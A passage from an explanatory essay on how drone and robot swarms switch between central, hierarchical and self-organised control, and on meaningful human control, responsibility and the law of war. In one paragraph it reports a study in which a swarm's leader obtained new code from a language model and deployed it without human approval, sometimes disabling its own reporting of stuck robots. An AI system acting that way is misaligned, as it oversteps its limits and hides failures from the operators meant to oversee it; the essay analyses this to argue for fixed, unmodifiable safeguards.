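| Decentralised | 42.1 seconds | 9.9 |
| Hierarchical | 34.0 seconds | 4.5 |
| Hybrid | 26.4 seconds | 3.9 |

Kelly and colleagues report in their abstract that the hybrid outperformed a centralised system by 19.2 per cent and cut messages to the operator by 23.1 per cent. Neither figure matches their detailed results, where 19.2 per cent is the hierarchy's improvement in waiting time over the decentralised swarm. The hybrid improved on the hierarchy by 22 per cent and sent about 13 per cent fewer messages.

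The hierarchy was not fully centralised, because it could have several leaders at once and some robots belonged to no tree. In a later doctoral thesis, Kelly calls it "highly centralised" and acknowledges that the work lacked a truly centralised system for comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a hybrid beats a central planner, but it suggests that a swarm can appoint leaders too readily. A leader that stops beside one or two stray events ties up robots away from the busy centre, and waiting for three events makes a good position more likely.

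When Kelly and colleagues removed the leaders' ability to move robots, the median wait rose to 45.9 seconds, slightly longer than in the decentralised swarm.

Simulation suits this kind of comparison because researchers can test each structure many times under the same conditions. But no person took part, and the number of messages is only a rough measure of workload. At 3.9 messages a second, an operator would get far too many to read. The simulated operator also gave no orders, so we don't know whether a person could redirect such a swarm.

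The robots could pass through one another too. Kelly explains that they might otherwise have become trapped inside the trees, and that the results therefore apply mainly to flying robots that can change height. The hybrid's advantage also shrank in larger swarms. With 25 robots, its waiting time was 37 per cent shorter than the decentralised swarm's, but with 500 it was only 14 per cent shorter.

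### Letting the swarm learn when to centralise

Engineers may not know the right threshold for a town they have never seen, so Kelly let the robots adjust two settings during the mission: how many events a robot must see to become a leader, and how long a member stays in a tree without seeing an event.

Tests with fixed settings showed that the best structure depends on what the operator wants. Waiting times for events were shortest when a leader needed four events and members left after 20 seconds. The operator got the fewest messages when a leader needed seven events and members left after 270 seconds. In the learning version, the operator could set how much weight the robots gave to short waits and to few messages.

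Each robot began with random settings, scored its own results and moved towards the best settings it had found or heard about. The median wait was 32.1 seconds, shorter than in the decentralised swarm but longer than with the threshold of three events that Kelly and colleagues had chosen. The first robots to lead trees got high scores, largely because their trees reduced the number of messages sent, so their settings spread before the swarm had tried enough alternatives. An operator of such a swarm can state a preference, but the resulting structure depends partly on chance.

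### A temporary nervous system

*Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* describes robots that build a single hierarchy for the whole group and repair it as they go. Each robot starts as the "brain", or leader, of a group of one. When two robots from different groups meet, they compare scores, and the one with the lower score joins the other's group, along with any robots below it. Robots then send sensor data up the hierarchy and movement instructions down it. The brain can steer the whole group even though each robot communicates only with those nearby. Robots can still avoid obstacles by themselves.

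A robot that loses contact with the one above it becomes the brain of the robots still below it. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over and keeps the same goals. An ordinary hierarchy replaces its leader in a similar way, but these robots can also split their hierarchy, merge it with another or rearrange it.

The researchers tested the design indoors with drones and small wheeled robots. The four missions were to cross a field of obstacles in formation, narrow the formation to fit between walls, choose the wider of two openings, and send a party to fetch missing robots. For each mission, the researchers report at least five trials with real robots, usually eight robots per trial, and 50 simulated trials with up to 65 robots. The robots completed every trial. To choose an opening, a robot that detected one left its group and raised its score according to the opening's width, so the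 others regrouped around whichever robot had found the wider one. The robots therefore chose both the route and the new leader in one collective decision.

Simulated groups of up to 125 robots always formed a single hierarchy within the time limit. With more than 125 but fewer than 220 robots, about 5 per cent of trials failed, and with 220 to 250, about 20 per cent failed. In other simulations, each of 65 robots had up to a two-thirds chance of failing, and the survivors regrouped and carried on. After a 30-second radio failure, the group left at most three robots behind. With real robots, though, losing a drone cut off some of the wheeled robots that depended on it.

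These results are good evidence of robustness, but the trials did not test human control because the robots worked without remote control. The design could help an operator, because the brain collects information about the whole group and the operator needs to contact only one robot. After the group splits, however, the operator has to contact two brains.

Merging could be worse, because the operator's orders could be lost. Suppose the operator tells one group to stay out of a street with a gas leak, and that group then merges with a second group that missed the order. If the second group has the higher score, its brain takes charge of both and may send robots into the street. The score is random by default, so which group's instructions the merged group follows would also be random. Designers could prevent this by passing the operator's orders on during a merger, or by giving a higher score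 to the group with the most recent order.

### Central control that can fall back

In *Facultative Swarming*, Zhou and Hunt (2026) propose a swarm that uses a central planner while conditions are good and switches to local coordination when central control becomes too difficult or dangerous. It might switch because the planner is overloaded, an opponent can trace its radio signals, or buildings cut off some of the robots. The switch can be limited to part of the swarm, such as the drones behind a tower block.

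Zhou and Hunt set different thresholds for switching and for switching back, so that robots don't keep changing structure. Suppose a drone switches to local coordination when it loses more than 40 per cent of its messages, and returns to the planner when it loses fewer than 20 per cent. At 30 per cent, it stays in whichever structure it is in, so an operator who knows both thresholds and the current losses also needs to know what happened earlier to tell which structure is active.

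In Zhou and Hunt's simulations, the system moved between an optimal planner, a faster approximate planner and local rules without switching back and forth too often. But the simulations tested only cases where the planner was overloaded. They used planning times from earlier benchmarks and did not include robots that keep moving during a switch.

This design shifts the trade-off between human control and robustness more than it removes it. In good conditions, the operator can read and edit a plan. If the link fails, the swarm can keep working, which a purely centralised swarm might not be able to do. But its behaviour is then hardest to predict, and the operator has the least information about it.

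### Does a command still mean the same thing?

The operator of a swarm that changes structure needs to know which structure is active, who or what can change it, and what each command will do afterwards. A centrally planned swarm and a flock are each difficult to control in their own way, but the operator can at least learn one set of effects. Here is how three commands might work if search drones could switch between a planner, auctions and flocking:

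| Command | Central planner | Auction | Flocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drone 12, search Mill Street" | Drone 12 goes there | Drone 12 bids, but another drone may win | No effect, because no drone has a street of its own |
| "Move east" | Each drone gets a new route | Drones bid for streets further east | The group gradually turns roughly east |
| "Stay out of this area" | The planner changes the routes | Drones stop bidding for streets there | Each drone turns back at the boundary |

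Only the boundary command has much the same effect in every control structure, and only if every drone stores the boundary. Designers could make stop orders, boundaries and failsafes work identically in every structure, so that the operator can rely on them without checking which structure is active. Software could translate other commands to suit the active structure, or warn the operator that, for example, drone 12 can no longer take individual orders.

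Even when an operator steers only one leader, the effect of the controls can change. *Design of a Formation Control System to Assist Human Operators* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes indoor blimps that follow one flown by hand. The system can make another blimp the leader, for instance during a sharp turn. This kept the formation stable in experiments, but the same controls then steer a different blimp.

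Operators can also redefine commands themselves. In *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026), an operator steers 50 simulated robots with hand gestures. The operator demonstrates a gesture and describes what it should do, and a language model writes the code. They can change what the gesture does while the robots are working. Each robot runs its own copy of the code, so one that missed a change could still respond to the gesture in the old way.

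A similar mixture arises whenever a change of structure spreads unevenly. Zhou and Hunt call this a "window of vulnerability", in which neither the plan's guarantees nor those of local coordination hold. If the change spread as slowly as the stop order in the earlier example with poor links, the swarm would stay mixed for five seconds. If two drones were due to cross the same junction at different times, and one abandons the timetable while the other still relies on it, they may arrive together. Having all the drones change at a set time would shorten this period, but not for a drone that missed the message.

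### Who decides when to switch

An operator who decides each switch knows which structure should be active, and may have a reason to switch that the robots can't detect. But the operator has to notice the need in time, and a failed link may prevent the order from arriving. If only the operator can make the switch, the swarm also depends on one person being available.

A fixed rule can work without the operator, and engineers can test it beforehand. But drones may measure different values, so some switch before others. An opponent who knows the rule could also jam the radio just enough to choose the swarm's structure. More complicated rules are harder to judge. Zhou and Hunt's version adds up drawbacks such as computing time and the risk of detection, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to weigh such different factors.

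Zhou and Hunt expect the planner to order every switch to local coordination, because it still has an overview of the swarm at that moment. But a drone that suddenly loses contact can't receive that order, so it needs its own rule for switching, much like a lost-link failsafe. If the planner was only overloaded, it can later order the robots back to central control, but robots that are cut off have to make that decision themselves.

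Robots may also abandon a planner because its orders look suspicious. This would protect a swarm from a hijacker, but a genuine order can look strange too, especially if the operator has just received information the robots lack. Signed orders would help the robots distinguish genuine orders from a hijacker's.

Software can also choose the structure case by case. *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation* (Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model choose between a centralised structure, a hierarchy and teams that drones form among themselves. The paper describes the model both as advising the operator and as changing the structure and then informing the operator, so it is unclear which of them makes the final decision.

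The simulation favours switching, but mainly because of its assumptions about energy. In a centralised swarm, each drone's radio power use rises by 5 watts for every drone in the swarm, so the centralised swarm never grew beyond 20 drones, far fewer than a real light show uses.

Swarms that reorganise themselves can respond fastest to what the robots find, but the operator may learn of a change only afterwards. This risk grows if the swarm can rewrite its own rules. In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025) gave a nervous-system swarm no code for avoiding obstacles. When the swarm got stuck, the brain requested a new program from a language model and sent it to the other robots without human approval. The swarm completed 17 of 20 simulated trials. In the other three, the new program removed the brain's means of detecting stuck robots, and the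 group left some behind. An operator who relied on the brain for information would not have known about the stuck robots either.

Zhu and colleagues suggest separating the code that a swarm may change from the code that it may not. The fixed code should include the stop order, the boundaries and the reports to the operator. A swarm could then follow a fixed rule when it loses its planner and, if the link allows, ask the operator before returning to it. Kelly recommends limiting the range of settings that robots can learn, to help them find good ones. If engineers had tested the whole range, the limits would also keep the swarm from adopting an untested structure.

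## Human responsibility for what a swarm does

Suppose an operator tells a swarm of drones to search the east bank of a river, and the drones coordinate their paths among themselves. One drone swerves to avoid another and injures a woman on a bridge. No person chose the path that led to the accident. The operator was in charge, but it is fair to blame them only if that role gave them enough control over what happened.

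### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Enough human control is usually called "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, the term remains vague and contested in law.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) defined such control more exactly. They began with a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia that keeps someone indoors while a person in the street needs help does not respond to reasons, and a brainwashed person acts through a process that is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated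 a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts, so that if either had been different, the system would have acted differently in the right way. Good results alone do not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention software that told photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A swarm that stayed clear of people only because everyone at the test site stood behind a fence would have the same flaw.

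The reasons a system responds to need not be the operator's. A drone that rejects a command to fly dangerously low may be responding to the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers. A system can also meet the condition while serving a bad goal, so a mission under meaningful human control can still be wrong.

The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who properly understood it. That person need not have been in control at the moment of an accident. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive safely but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

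A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present but provides neither condition. Longo concludes in the November 2026 report on drone swarms in disaster response that control becomes meaningful through the conditions operators work under, not through having a human in the loop. These conditions are what operators can see, how the display shows uncertainty, whether they can challenge and override the system, and how their organisation judges their decisions afterwards.

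Longo's main example is remote triage, in which drones are used to help decide which casualties need help first. In one study, heart-rate readings from a drone were off by 14.3 beats a minute overall, and a third of the recordings failed. If the screen reduces all this to one confidence score, the operator has little information to judge by, but the log will still record that a person approved the triage category. Longo's report reviews other work and does not test how much information the operator would need.

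### How each type of swarm meets the conditions

| Type | How a person's reasons reach the robots | Who could understand what the swarm may do |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Through one plan, if the planner can take them into account | Whoever writes or checks the plan |
| Hierarchical | Through every layer of leaders | Whoever knows the plan and how leaders replace one another |
| Consensus | Through bids, votes or signed orders, unless the robots filter them out | Whoever knows the decision rule and how it can fail |
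| Emergent | Through each robot's rules, sensors and map | Whoever has tested the behaviour of the whole group |

Longo divides tracking into responding to facts and responding to people's purposes and changing instructions. A swarm can do one without the other. A planner can apply a new instruction to every robot at once, but a fixed plan may not respond to the facts, as when the Melbourne drones followed their programme in wind they could not resist. Robots in a flock can react to an obstacle within a fraction of a second, but they cannot take account of an operator's reason that their rules do not cover. A consensus swarm can fail in a third way if its safeguard against faulty robots discards the operator's warning about a crane.

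Emergence seems to make tracing harder. Hälterlein argues that unpredictable group behaviour makes it difficult to hold a supervising operator responsible, because even a small change has an uncertain effect on the whole swarm. But tracing does not require anyone to forecast each robot's path. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot predict the result but is still responsible for it, because they knowingly chose a random method.

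The comparison with a coin toss is limited because a coin has two known outcomes, whereas a swarm might do something nobody had considered. An operator who knows that a flock may pass a tower on either side, and accepts both possibilities, can be held responsible for either. If nobody knew that the flock could split and send half its drones over a crowd, it is much less clear that anyone understood the system well enough to be responsible for that outcome. The operator might still be responsible for launching the flock without finding out what it could do.

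### Is the operator's burden unfair?

Verbruggen fears that swarms place an unfair burden on operators. She takes the argument from Johansen's work on autonomous systems in general and extends it to swarms. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are fairly responsible only for what they control.
2. A swarm reduces the operator's control, because it is mentally demanding and hard to direct.
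3. If a mission goes badly wrong, others will still hold the operator accountable.
4. The operator may therefore carry an unfair burden.

Verbruggen considers it essential that people remain completely accountable for what such systems do, which is why she calls the problem a dilemma. She also cites Coeckelbergh's concern that directing many networked machines may weaken people's sense of responsibility. Operators could then get more of the blame for a mission even though they feel less responsible for it.

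The first premise is too strong if "control" means full control. Longo draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie, who compares responsible people to participants in traffic. Drivers act largely without conscious thought, but they are responsible for their driving because they can generally recognise reasons and respond to them. The premise also depends on what responsibility involves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A fire service might therefore owe the injured woman compensation even if nobody had committed a crime.

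Whether the second premise is true depends on the outcome in question. The operator in the example had almost no control over the drone's last swerve, but may have had good control over whether any drones flew near the bridge, since a boundary around it would have worked in every type of swarm. The lack of control over single drones is a poor excuse if the operator could have drawn that boundary and knew people were there. It is a good excuse if the software had no way to set boundaries, or if the operator sent one and the screen wrongly showed that every drone had received it.

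The third premise is a prediction about how people assign blame. Longo supports it with Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for failures of the wider system, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Designers can excuse themselves by saying they built only an early version, testers by saying it met the requirements, and managers by saying they relied on experts. But people do not always blame only the person nearest the machine. The Melbourne investigators, for example, looked beyond the pilot to the company's training and procedures.

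I would be wrong to measure the burden only in blame, though, because operators can also suffer guilt that no court or employer imposes.

 Longo cites research in which remote operators felt they had failed morally even though they had broken no rule.

The argument therefore works only for operators who lacked the knowledge or power to prevent the harm. It does not show that every swarm puts its operator in an unfair position.

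### Sharing responsibility with designers and commanders

Responsibility could be divided more fairly according to what each person could decide. Longo sketches such a division, in which engineers answer for whether the display communicates uncertainty faithfully. The operator answers for monitoring the swarm and deciding when to step in. The mission commander answers for the swarm's objectives, the acceptable risk and the decision to deploy it. The organisation answers for training and procedures.

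In the bridge accident, the engineers would bear much of the responsibility if the screen had hidden the drones crowding together. The commander would bear more if they had sent the swarm over a busy bridge to save a few minutes. Armed forces already divide control over targeting in a similar way. Longo cites earlier research by Ekelhof which found that no single person has full control over it, even without autonomous weapons.

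Four people who share responsibility can easily all avoid it, since each can blame the other three. Responsibility has to be divided before the mission, and each person's share has to match their real authority. For example, an operator cannot reasonably be held responsible for failing to abort if their commander forbade it.

Operators also have a duty to check a system before they take charge of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who should establish before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. Pilots depend on engineers and inspectors for this, so if a pilot checks properly and could not have found a fault, responsibility may lie with the engineers or inspectors. Designers have to make such checks possible. A swarm operator should likewise ask what the "stop" command does and where the drones go if they lose the link. If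 the failsafe is bad, an operator who never asked about it shares the responsibility, though one who asked and was given a false answer may not.

This still leaves a gap, because tracing requires an understanding of both the flocking rules and the town. The engineers may understand the rules but never have seen the town, and the fire service knows only the town. Testing the swarm together on local streets, or at least on a realistic map of them, would combine their knowledge.

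### Approving limits in place of single actions

Longo holds that meaningful human control requires people to control the mission's purpose, its boundaries, morally important classifications and the review afterwards, and to be able to intervene where feasible. It does not require a person to direct every drone movement. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli likewise think that human involvement has to shift towards the swarm as a whole to remain effective.

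For weapons, this is more controversial. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a disagreement between Roorda, who thinks NATO's procedures for planning attacks can preserve meaningful control, and O'Connell and Asaro, who insist that a person decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Much depends on how quickly the facts can change. If an operator approves a strike because the nearest civilian is 100 metres away, that civilian, walking at 1.5 metres a second, could reach the target in just over a minute. The approval may then be out of date, unless the weapon can detect people and respond to them.

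The drone software company Auterion (2026) announced in January that one operator had commanded three drones that struck three separate targets at the same time on a military range in Florida. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of lethal force. The software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance between the drones and the final guidance to the target. The operator therefore made the decision to use force but did not directly control the last part of the flight.

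The company does not say how long before impact the operator authorised the strike, or whether they could still withdraw the authorisation. These details matter more for human control than the number of drones. Little is likely to change at a target in five seconds, but a bus could arrive in ten minutes. Three targets are also few enough to approve one by one. At ten seconds each, approving 300 targets would take 50 minutes, so an army that wanted to strike them all at once would have to approve some of them well before the strike or approve them as a group.

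People can also leave the choice of target to the machine. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose its target with the help of a map drawn by people. A map can show what people have decided about places, but not who or what will be there when the drone arrives. Only one drone was involved, so the problem does not come from coordination between drones.

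### Refusing to launch

If nobody understands a swarm well enough to answer for what it does, the only option left is not to use it. The main decision then returns to the commander, who is responsible for launching a swarm whose effects nobody could foresee, much as a drunk driver is responsible for choosing to drive.

Refusing to use a swarm can also do harm, since a fire service that keeps its drones on the ground may leave a family on a roof. It seems reasonable to demand more foresight when heavy drones fly over a crowd than when light ones search empty flooded streets, and much more when drones carry weapons. Verbruggen mentions Cummings's proposal to certify only systems that have proved better than people at complex, safety-critical tasks. This standard would be hard for an emergent swarm to meet, because engineers need very many realistic tests to rule out rare failures.

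Operators also need to be able to refuse without being punished. The Melbourne pilot had serious doubts but launched with the client waiting. Asking pilots whether they are confident does little good if they cannot practically say no.

### What the law of war requires

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whether one soldier or a hundred robots carry it out. Two of its principles bear directly on swarms. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military targets from civilians and civilian objects. The principle of precaution requires them to take feasible steps to check the target and avoid harming civilians.

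Verbruggen thinks precaution will be difficult. Legal advisers normally assess an attack before launch, and the operator of a drone or aircraft checks again before the final engagement. Delayed signals, scarce bandwidth and simple sensors make that second check harder in a swarm. If the swarm devises its own way to carry out the mission, nobody can guarantee that the result will be lawful. Her more unusual concern, about distinction, is that an enemy will probably shoot down some of the drones, and any unexploded weapons they carried could later kill civilians. A centrally planned swarm would pose the same danger.

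She also points out that robots may have some freedom in carrying out an attack even when people choose the targets. The operator's approval can sensibly be taken to cover what each robot then decides if the operator could assess the legally important consequences of all the options left open. Suppose an operator approves an attack on one vehicle, and the drones settle which of them will strike. If the drones carry identical weapons and approach from the same side, the choice of drone makes no legal difference, and the approval plausibly covers it. If they may also choose the direction, and an approach from the east would endanger a school, the operator has to have considered that approach or ruled it out.

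Approving a whole category of target covers less than approving a specific target. A person who approves "tanks in this valley" has not judged whether to attack a tank whose crew is surrendering. That tank still fits the category, but attacking it is no longer lawful, and recognising this takes a new judgement. Hälterlein reports that some supporters of autonomous weapons, including representatives of states, nevertheless consider it enough for a person to define the types of target beforehand.

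States also have to review new weapons before using them, but Verbruggen says many lack adequate procedures for this. A review of a swarm would need to cover the group's behaviour, because a drone that is lawful by itself may join a group that nobody can direct with enough care.

### What governments have agreed to

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but swarms have been only a small part of those discussions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote the chair's summary of a 2016 meeting, according to which it would be "unclear how meaningful human control could be maintained" if swarms multiplied the force of such weapons.

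States have found it hard to agree on the phrase "meaningful human control". Verbruggen wrote in 2019 that Russia considered a focus on it politicising and the United States considered it divisive. In October 2025, Hälterlein described a different idea, the "human on the loop", as central to the positions of many states, including the United States. Under this approach, a person sets the mission's purpose and can abort it at any moment, but does not have to make the tactical decisions. The accompanying American formula is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not specify how much judgement is appropriate or when someone has to exercise it.

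This position relies heavily on the power to abort. If a stop order reaches only 95 of 100 drones, the operator is on the loop for only those 95.

### Who answers for a civil flight

The 500 drones in Melbourne had one pilot in command, so a civil swarm can have a single person formally in charge. That does not settle who is to blame after an accident. Safety investigations, like those into the Melbourne and Orlando shows, look for causes, while courts decide liability and guilt.

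Emergency services may have further duties. Longo notes that the European Union's AI Act classes AI systems for emergency dispatch and patient triage as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. That requirement does not by itself identify who answers for a mistake, and Longo leaves open who carries clinical responsibility when a drone puts a casualty in the wrong category. A fire service could at least name the responsible person before the flight and give them the information and authority to overrule the drone.
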